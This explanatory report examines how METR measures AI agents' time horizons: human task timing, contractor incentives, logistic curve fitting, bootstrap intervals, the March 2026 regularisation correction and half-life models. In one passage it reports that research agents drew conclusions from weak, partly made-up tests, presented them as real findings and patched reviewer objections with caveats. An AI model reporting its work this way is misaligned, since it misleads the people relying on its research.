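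The speedrun suits this kind of measurement because progress is steady and anyone can check a result in minutes. It has some bearing on larger models, because companies and researchers have widely adopted Muon, a training method that a contestant invented for it. But METR (2026) warned in April that what works for a model this small may matter little for one a thousand times larger. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, which were all newer than the models it tested. METR also did not test people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use AI.

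An expenditure horizon exists only as long as agents' returns diminish sooner than people's. If an agent's returns stayed above people's at every budget, the two return curves would never cross, and there would be no horizon. METR notes that if this happened across all leading AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

### Work that needs judgment

The speedrun's organisers had already chosen training time as the measure to improve. For research without such a measure, evaluators have to rely on people's opinions. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to scientific conferences, where reviewers assess them without knowing who wrote them. In 2025, for example, the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance.

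Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because conference reviewing is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also easily submit many papers and report only the ones that get in.

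Kirgis and colleagues used what they call shadow evaluations. They found two research teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public, and gave each paper's central question to an agent. One question concerned "personas" and the other TabPFN, a model for data in tables. The agent could search the web, but the answers weren't online yet. Each team, which had spent months on its question, then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

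The agent used Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional credit for graphics processors. It did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The highest mark either paper received was 3 out of 4, for originality. The authors mainly complained that the choice of data and experiments followed no clear principle and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

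The agents' early ideas were close to those of the human authors. The agents then tested these ideas on small datasets, some of them made up, and presented the negative results as real findings, although the tests were too weak to support them. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They also spent less than half of their model budget, even though Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use the rest, and they ignored the paper's length limit.

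Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get AI reviews of their drafts. In dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text when they should have redesigned the experiments.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question, but that bias can't fully explain their negative reviews, since the AI reviewers had no such stake and were also negative. The scaffold probably doesn't explain the failures, because Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all of them again when they repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. They had not yet tested Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5, so their results show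 what agents could do in mid-2026 but not how quickly agents are improving.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also included tests of judgment. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The result for evaluation design is less clear. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if a design could clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use, but Newsroom America doesn't explain where the bar was. The ratings suggest that models improved at this task during the year. They are weak evidence that a model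 could take over the work, particularly since only one organisation's staff did the scoring.

Training methods may explain part of the gap between these results and those on programming tasks. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts at problems, which is easiest when a program can check the answers. The research organisation Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have accelerated similarly on work that is harder to check. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects that trends on such work will remain difficult to establish.

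## How is the human time for a task established?

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human times behind it. If METR lists a task at two hours when it takes people four, an agent that completes it gets credit for half the work it did. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts on 148 tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. METR's researchers estimated the length of another 21 tasks.

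### The testers and their pay

METR hired contractors to do the HCAST tasks. The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and voices to catch cheating.

An attempt ended when the contractor reached the target score, submitted wrong work or gave up. METR paid for no more than eight hours on any one task. Contractors earned a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than everyone else who tried the task, so a contractor who got stuck could often earn more by guessing or quitting and moving on. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded.

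On RE-Bench, the contractors had no target and tried to score as high as they could in eight hours. Each problem therefore counts as an eight-hour task, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The contractors could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than people would reach without them.

METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks, which take seconds. The usual set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds to a recorded time, so METR built a web app for these tasks. The app started timing after the general instructions and stopped when the employee chose an answer. Employees did each multiple-choice task four times and each fill-in task three times, and 236 of their 249 attempts succeeded.

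Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The length of a short task therefore depends partly on how long its instructions take to read. This may be one reason for Fithian's finding that difficulty for models hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

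### From several attempts to one length

METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For three attempts, this is the cube root of the three times multiplied together. People's times for the same task tend to differ by ratios, so one person might need half the typical time and another double. The geometric mean treats half and double as equally far from the middle, whereas an ordinary average gives the slow person more weight. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean also predicted models' success better than an ordinary average did. According to METR, using ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer.

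Suppose four contractors try a task. Three finish in one, two and four hours, and the fourth is still working at the eight-hour limit. METR drops the fourth attempt and takes the geometric mean of the other three times (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), so the task counts as two hours long.

An agent that completes the task gets credit for a two-hour task, but the failed attempt shows that at least one skilled person needed more than eight hours. Even if the fourth contractor had finished just after the limit, the geometric mean of all four times would be about 2 hours 50 minutes, or 41% longer.

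Treating every failure as a finishing time would be just as wrong. If the fourth contractor had quit after half an hour to start a better-paying task, including that half hour would cut the estimated length to 1 hour 25 minutes. Survival analysis avoids this by treating a failed attempt only as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it. A failure after eight hours then changes the estimate a lot, while an early exit has very little effect. METR acknowledges that this method would increase its estimates of task length.

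Kwa and colleagues dropped failed attempts for two reasons. Including them would have required many more attempts, to estimate how people's chance of success on each task rises with time. They also thought that many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or lack of the right expertise. But they accept that dropping failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. This would mean that METR has underestimated how capable the best models are, and perhaps also how fast models are improving.

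Failed attempts therefore count against agents but not against people. When Kwa and colleagues scored their human testers the same way as models, the testers' time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid them for up to eight. OpenAI's o3 had already exceeded 1.5 hours in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues think the way they paid testers made the human figure artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, argues that these imperfect human results are still a better standard than a fixed success rate for judging progress towards human-level ability, and that models would match them in roughly 2026 or 2027.

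### Lengths that nobody timed

METR estimated the human time for the 21 tasks without a successful timed attempt, drawing on the lengths of similar tasks and on informal test runs, which did not follow its strict timing conditions.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticizes how the length of one HCAST task was estimated. METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had to recruit, and both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor was honest and trusts the tester, but has very little confidence in estimates made this way.

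Such an incentive would make the estimated tasks look too long, and dropping failures makes the timed tasks look too short. If the longest tasks are mostly estimated, the two errors together would exaggerate the difference in length between medium and long tasks, and so overstate the progress of a model that advances from medium tasks to long ones.

Human times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates. In January 2026, METR reported that only 5 of the 31 TH1.1 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite. Some or all of the five may be RE-Bench problems, which are eight hours long by definition.

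These estimates matter much more for a model such as Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, than they did in early 2025, when the best models had horizons of under two hours. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. The longer tasks of November 2026 are even harder to time, and Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and human timing together in an appendix.

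### Contractors and maintainers

Even a carefully measured time depends on what the person already knows. A maintainer who has worked on a program for years may remember a similar bug, know which file to open, and know whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. None of this is in the task description, so a contractor with the same general skill has to find it out or work without it.

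Kwa and colleagues' finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers comes from five recent issues in METR's own code, one of which they split into two jobs. The maintainers graded the fixes as they would grade a colleague's. Both groups have recorded times for four of the six jobs:

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Grade of contractor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
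| Add a missing reweighting to a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Second half of the split issue (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Write simple comments across ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

A grade of 1 means the maintainers could merge the fix as it was, and 0.75 means it had small flaws but was acceptable. The fix graded 0.25 needed changes before it could be merged, so the contractor had not finished the job after 113 minutes, and the true ratio for that job is higher than 5.5.

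The contractors' extra time was fairly similar on all four jobs, between 64 and 93 minutes. This suggests that they needed a roughly fixed amount of time to get to know the code. If so, the ratio of contractor time to maintainer time would be much smaller on a job that takes a maintainer a whole day. The one long job in the set, which took a maintainer almost four hours, can't be used to test this because there is no contractor time for it. Four small jobs are too few to settle the question, and large jobs may also require more background knowledge.

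Kwa and colleagues gave the same jobs to three models of 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. In about 30 attempts, the models never succeeded in adding the comments across ten files, a job that took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The contractor's time fits that result better. The contractors' times match the models' performance, but the two groups didn't face quite the same difficulties. Contractors had to ask what DVC was, a tool that the project used, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger body of code.

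METR designed the HCAST tasks to need little background, so the gap between newcomers and insiders should be smaller on them. The contractors were also probably better than the average software engineer, which would have the opposite effect, making METR's tasks look shorter than they are for most engineers.

Errors in time estimates can distort a trend when they affect short tasks more than long ones, as a check on SWE-bench Verified shows. The benchmark's estimates are for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR's contractors tried four tasks listed at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks listed at one to four hours took them two to three hours, within the estimated range.

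Weak models mostly solve the easy tasks, so underestimating how long these tasks take humans lowers the time horizons of weak models most. Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 50 seconds with the SWE-bench Verified estimates, compared with more than six minutes on METR's tasks. The stronger o1 has a horizon of 51 minutes with the SWE-bench Verified estimates, compared with 39 minutes on METR's tasks. Progress therefore looks faster on SWE-bench Verified, where the horizon doubled about every 70 days, than on METR's tasks, where it doubled every 143 days among 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the faulty time estimates explain part of the difference.

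### Witkin's objection

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the human sample. By his account of the paper that introduced HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts, and METR found most of these people through its employees' professional networks. The 286 successful attempts average about three for each of the 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite, and probably fewer for the hard ones. Witkin argues that no one can generalise from three people in one social circle to all software engineers.

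He also objects that METR paid contractors by the hour ($50 to $100 before bonuses), so someone who worked slowly earned more. If contractors did work slowly, METR's estimates of task length are too high, which makes the models look more capable than they are.

The bonuses weaken this second point. According to Witkin, a contractor who succeeded got a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on the task, and the fastest got another bonus at the full rate. At $80 an hour and an average of two hours, a contractor would earn $80 for succeeding and $160 more for being fastest. Taking an hour longer than necessary would also earn $80, but an hour on the next task would pay the same and offer a chance at new bonuses. Working slowly therefore makes sense mainly for someone who has no next task. Kwa and colleagues saw the opposite problem, with people hurrying or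 quitting.

Recruiting from METR's circle may also have made the models look less capable, which is the opposite of Witkin's concern. If METR's contacts are unusually good engineers, they finish tasks faster than ordinary engineers would, and the models compare less well. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out. A commenter on Witkin's essay in Transformer suggested that he write down his predictions for testers with different incentives and take them to METR or another group that could run the experiment.

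In January 2026, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors answered criticisms of this kind for METR, without naming Witkin. He conceded that top engineers would be faster than METR's testers, that most tasks with measured times had been attempted only a few times, and that different conventions could change horizons by more than a quarter. He argued that METR had applied its conventions consistently and that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. Even a twofold or threefold error is small on that scale, so the doubling time should hardly change.

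This is a good answer for the long-run trend, but it doesn't help someone judge whether a model with a five-hour horizon can do five hours of an ordinary programmer's work. That judgment depends heavily on which people were timed, and Witkin is right that METR's sample cannot represent the profession.

### How much errors in the human times matter

METR's calculation treats each task's length as an exact number, so its confidence intervals don't account for uncertainty in that length. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a separate reanalysis, does the same because its author lacked the raw data, and warns that its intervals are too narrow as a result. In March 2026, METR (2026) considered letting a task's difficulty for models differ from what its human time would suggest. It thought this was relatively unlikely to move results outside the existing intervals, but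 said this was unclear.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) recalculated the horizons and the trend, allowing for failed attempts, the small number of people per task and the task lengths that METR had only estimated. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

The horizons themselves were less stable. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, because random errors on separate tasks partly cancel out. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase of that size would raise Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on TH1.1 from 320 minutes to roughly 410 to 470 minutes.

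Witkin's objection implies an error shared by all tasks, which would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from 2 hours 20 minutes to more than 12 hours, a range about as wide as its published confidence interval. If horizons double every seven months, the same error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over eight months, but would not change the doubling time.

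This is a forum post by one pseudonymous author, and AI wrote nearly all of the code, which is public. Its results are consistent with METR's expectation that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates, but they need an independent check.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data to do so. If METR had assigned tasks this way, the hard tasks would look too short, because the other testers would have taken longer on them. The error would grow with difficulty, which would change the doubling time.

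This bias could distort estimates of recent progress about twice as much as estimates of the long-run trend. There are about 13 doublings between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. If the long tasks should count as twice as long, there would be 14, and the doubling time would be about 7% shorter. But there are only six doublings between GPT-4o, at five minutes on TH1.1, and Opus 4.5, so a seventh would shorten the doubling time by 14%.

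## How do passes and failures become a time horizon?

After testing a model, METR has a list of attempts, each recorded with how long the task takes a human and whether the model passed. It fits a smooth curve to this list to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve uses the results at all task lengths together. METR could instead group the tasks by length and look for a group in which the model passes half the time, but some groups would be small. TH1 has only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so a few unusually easy or hard ones can change that group's success rate a lot. However, fitting a curve requires METR to assume something about its shape, and this assumption matters most for models that can do nearly everything in the suite.

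### The formula

Kwa and colleagues used a standard method called logistic regression. For a task that takes people a time t, it gives the model's chance of success as:

success probability = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, t is the task's length, and β (beta) is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β from the model's results. The base-2 logarithm, log₂, rises by one each time a duration doubles, so log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. If h is four hours, a one-hour task is two doublings below the horizon and a 16-hour task is two above it.

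The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when x is 0, about 88% when x is 2 and about 12% when x is −2. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, x is 0, so the predicted success rate is 50% whatever the slope.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on TH1 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers are enough to calculate β. There are 3.42 doublings between 27 and 289 minutes, and σ(x) reaches 80% when x is about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 3.42 gives a β of about 0.41. The formula then predicts a success rate for any task length:

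| Human time for the task | Doublings from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.27 below | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 3.42 below | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1.27 below | 63% |
| 289 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.73 above | 43% |
| 40 hours | 3.05 above | 22% |

The curve falls slowly. Opus 4.5 should fail about one in seven tasks that take people 15 minutes, yet complete more than a fifth of those that take 40 hours. The 40-hour figure is much less reliable than the others because it comes from extending the curve past METR's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours.

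Published slopes are directly comparable only if they use the same logarithm base. METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions uses natural logarithms in the formula, which gives the same curve for Opus 4.5 but a β of 0.58.

### Fitting the curve

METR chooses h and β by maximum likelihood. Any pair of values gives a probability for each pass and failure on the list, and METR looks for the pair that makes the actual results most probable. In symbols, it maximises this sum over all tasks:

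w × (S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p))

S is the share of attempts at the task that the model passed, p is the success rate the curve predicts, and w is the task's weight. The logarithms penalize confident mistakes heavily. If the model fails a task on which the curve predicted a 90% chance of success, the sum falls by 2.3. If the curve predicted a 99.9% chance, the sum falls by 6.9.

The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. In a family of 16 similar tasks, each task counts as a quarter of a task, so the family counts as four tasks instead of 16, as it would with equal weights. METR found that dropping the weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

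METR fits each model separately and doesn't use release dates at this stage, so the curve does not favour any particular trend over time.

The fitted curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. If a model improves on long tasks that it used to pass about a fifth of the time, the curve becomes shallower, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at any task. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors acknowledged this in METR's January 2026 note and said that a more flexible curve would be better. METR had kept the simple curve because it was easy to understand, there were too few tasks to estimate many more parameters, and it was faster to fit, which mattered because reproducing the analysis already took about 300,000 fits.

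This amount of data is too small to estimate horizons at very high success rates, whichever curve is used. The January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

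### What the confidence interval covers

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which means repeating the analysis on random samples of its own data. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as in the original suite, so some families appear two or three times and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family in the same way, and attempts within each task. It then recalculates the weights and fits a new curve. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the resulting horizons.

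Drawing whole families matters because similar tasks tend to have similar results. Repeated attempts at one task are even more alike. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent and succeeded at the rates the curve predicts, the figure would have been about 60%. A seventh or eighth attempt at the same task therefore adds less information than a new task would.

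The interval mainly shows how much a horizon depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. For Opus 4.5 on TH1, it ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 1.8 to 21 hours). According to the January note, it was entirely unclear whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval does not cover errors in the curve's shape or in the human times.

Comparisons between models are more certain than the separate intervals suggest, because some of the error affects every model. For example, if the suite happens to contain easy long tasks, every model's horizon will be too high. Different models also tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 according to Kwa and colleagues. Two models can therefore differ clearly in ability even if their intervals overlap. Still, the January note advises readers not to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the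 previous best.

### When a model fails too few tasks

On TH1, the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, while the estimate was only 2.6 times the lower limit. The suite had many tasks that were easy enough for Opus 4.5 but few that were clearly too hard. TH1.1 has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more. METR reported that the interval on TH1.1 narrowed to 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320 minutes, with the upper limit 2.3 times the estimate.

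Within weeks, the interval was wide again, at 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. As Lee explains, the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Its many successes on shorter tasks make a horizon of two or three hours very unlikely. METR needs failures to set an upper limit, and Opus 4.6 had few. Some of the bootstrap's random samples leave out most of the long tasks it failed. The fitted curve then hardly drops over the range of task lengths in the data and crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

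With so few informative tasks, each one has a large effect on the horizon. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, and when METR left these out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. METR traced the fall to RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench problems, Opus 4.5 had passed 0 to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 86 to 100%.

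Memorisation could have explained this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of it. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is very good at problems that involve improving a score. If so, the higher estimate is legitimate, but a handful of problems still accounts for most of the nearly five-hour difference.

Longer horizons are even harder to measure with this suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

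### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes, although the model's passes and failures had not changed.

The mistake involved regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values to keep a fit from following chance patterns in a small dataset. METR's program applied a penalty proportional to β². Steeper curves have a larger β, so the penalty made every fitted curve shallower than the results alone implied. In effect, METR had assumed that success declines slowly with task length, and it later said it had no good reason to pull the slope towards zero. The corrected program uses a penalty too small to have any practical effect.

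A small change in slope can move a strong model's horizon by hours. Suppose a model passes 70% of four-hour tasks, in a suite with few longer ones. If the slope, β, is 0.50, the model's curve crosses 50% at about 13 hours. If β is 0.45, the curve falls more slowly and crosses at nearly 15. Most of the evidence about a weak model comes from failures on tasks longer than its horizon, and a shallower curve fitted to those failures crosses 50% at a shorter length. By flattening the curves, the penalty had therefore made weak models' horizons too short. It had also lowered the 80% horizons of models in general.

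The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is small compared with their confidence intervals. But the error had systematically raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which exaggerated the difference between them.

### Failures on easy tasks

Even without the penalty, the fitted curve can be too shallow. The logistic function predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but even strong models occasionally fail them. Each such failure adds a lot to the loss that the fit minimizes, so a few of them can flatten the whole curve.

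METR tested how much this matters by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A model with a strictly better record would therefore have scored lower on METR's main measure. The effect on the 50% horizon was large only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was closest to the end of the suite, but the best model is usually in that position.

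Failures on longer tasks can also distort the curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes but passed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. It passed none between two and four hours, and these failures pulled the curve down across the shorter tasks too. The curve fits those results poorly, but the 60% has a margin of error of 15 percentage points, and METR's interval for this model on TH1 reached 94 minutes. With the added tasks of TH1.1, the estimate was 60 minutes, so the original figure does not seem to have been badly wrong.

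METR tried about ten other ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results. One capped the success rate at 99.5% to allow for an occasional careless failure. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or curves with no fixed formula. Across the reasonable alternatives, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon, and their estimates generally stayed within METR's published interval.

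To compare these methods, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every model. METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each model, which apparently adds more noise than information.

The alternatives also agreed more closely once METR made a rough correction for random errors in the human times. Four kinds of curve then put Opus 4.6's horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, though METR warns against relying on these numbers. Counting the human testers' failed attempts would push the estimate back up. The published 12 hours could therefore be too high or too low by several hours, even if METR's tasks were perfectly representative.

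### Does each doubling make a task equally harder?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI systems by the same amount. Going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task should add as much difficulty as going from a four-hour task to an eight-hour one. A graph of difficulty against the logarithm of human time would then be a straight line.

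In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several short pieces joined end to end. A spline can be steep in one place and flat in another. Theirs could never slope downwards, so longer tasks could not count as easier on average. The formula becomes:

success probability = σ(α − β × f(log₂ t))

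Here α (alpha) is the AI system's ability, and f is the spline, which converts human time into difficulty. All 26 systems share the same spline and the same β. METR had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one to each model, and these predicted no better than its simpler curves. Sharing one spline gives much more data for estimating its shape.

Nguyen and Fithian's other version uses item-response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. A question that even strong students miss is rated as hard, and a student who answers hard questions correctly is rated as strong. Kwa and colleagues had borrowed the logistic curve from this field, but they set each task's difficulty from its human time instead of estimating it from the results.

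In Nguyen and Fithian's model, human time predicts a task's difficulty only on average. Individual tasks and whole families of tasks can be harder or easier than is typical for their length. The model also accounts for the similarity of repeated attempts. The horizon is the task length at which the chance of success, averaged over the difficulties that tasks of that length can have, is 50%.

The spline was nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was flat, so equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal gains in ability. If 3-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally hard, a model that passes slightly under half of the 3-minute tasks will also pass slightly under half of the 25-minute tasks. A small improvement can raise it above half on both, which moves its horizon from less than 3 minutes to more than 25.

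To check whether the more flexible models predicted better, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. They compared the predictions on 12 scores. One type, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Both new models did better on all 12 scores than a logistic curve with a shared slope, which did better than METR's standard method on 11 of them.

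Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, which can happen because METR calculates those intervals by assuming the straight line is correct. But for most individual systems, the difference in prediction was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are almost the same. The study therefore gives little reason to revise the horizon of a model such as Opus 4.6, and it does not narrow that horizon's interval.

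Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with their own estimates of ability, α. After they rescaled α to fit METR's chart, the two sets of numbers were nearly identical, with METR's horizons accounting for 99.6% of the variation. METR's chart therefore shows well how far apart the models are in ability, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. For example, METR's estimate of about four minutes for GPT-4 may place it correctly relative to other models even if GPT-4 doesn't complete half of the tasks of that length.

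The straight line fits well between 30 minutes and the end of the suite, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must continue. Tasks that take people weeks might be much harder for AI systems than the line predicts, or barely harder than tasks that take a day. An evaluator who adds longer tasks to a suite must recheck the relation between human time and difficulty before treating a doubling of the horizon as the same gain as earlier doublings.

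## Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks?

A longer task has more steps that can go wrong and is more likely to include something the agent can't do at all. An agent that fails because of a chance slip may succeed on another try, but one that lacks an ability the task needs will fail every time. METR's success curve can't distinguish between these explanations because it only shows how often agents succeed at each task length.

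### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, developed the first explanation. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next minute, after success so far, the hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate, success falls with task length in the same way that a radioactive material decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

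success probability = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares an agent's chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of one working day has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, but only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Success would fall in this way if a task were a chain of subtasks and the agent had to get every one right. The agent's chance of completing the task would be the product of its chances on the subtasks, so dividing an hour's work into six ten-minute steps or sixty one-minute steps would give the same result. Ord took the good fit of this model as indirect evidence that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

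The formula also gives the horizon at any success rate p as h × log₂(1/p). For 80%, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99%, log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. Going from 99% to 99.9% divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord compared this with METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's figure was 15. He also drew his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that it fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one.

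The model did not fit people as well. The testers' 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, so a 12-hour task is eight half-lives long, and a constant hazard rate would give them a 0.4% success rate. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for four half-lives.) The testers actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the result might come from combining testers of different ability.

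### The same 50% horizon, very different 99% horizons

Claude Opus 4.5 is a harder test for the half-life model. Its 50% horizon on TH1 was 289 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27. The two curves differ even more at higher success rates:

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant hazard rate | Horizon on METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
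| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

Both 99% figures come from extrapolating a curve into a range where METR has too few tasks to check it, and 0.1 seconds is shorter than any task in the suite.

The comparison at 80% probably makes Ord's model look less accurate than it is. METR calculated the 27-minute figure before its March 2026 correction, so the penalty in its fitting program probably lowered it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refits METR's data without a meaningful penalty and with a somewhat different selection and weighting of tasks. In that fit, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon on TH1 is about 25% of its 50% horizon, compared with 9% in METR's figures and 32% in Ord's model.

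Zhao's fits still show that Ord's model is too optimistic about short tasks. In all 15 results for strong models, five on TH1 and ten on TH1.1, the 80% horizon is a smaller share of the 50% horizon than the 32% Ord's model predicts. The share ranges from 29% for GPT-5 on TH1 to 10% for Claude Opus 4.6 on TH1.1.

### A failure rate that seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change as a task goes on. It adds one parameter, k, to Ord's formula:

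success probability = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

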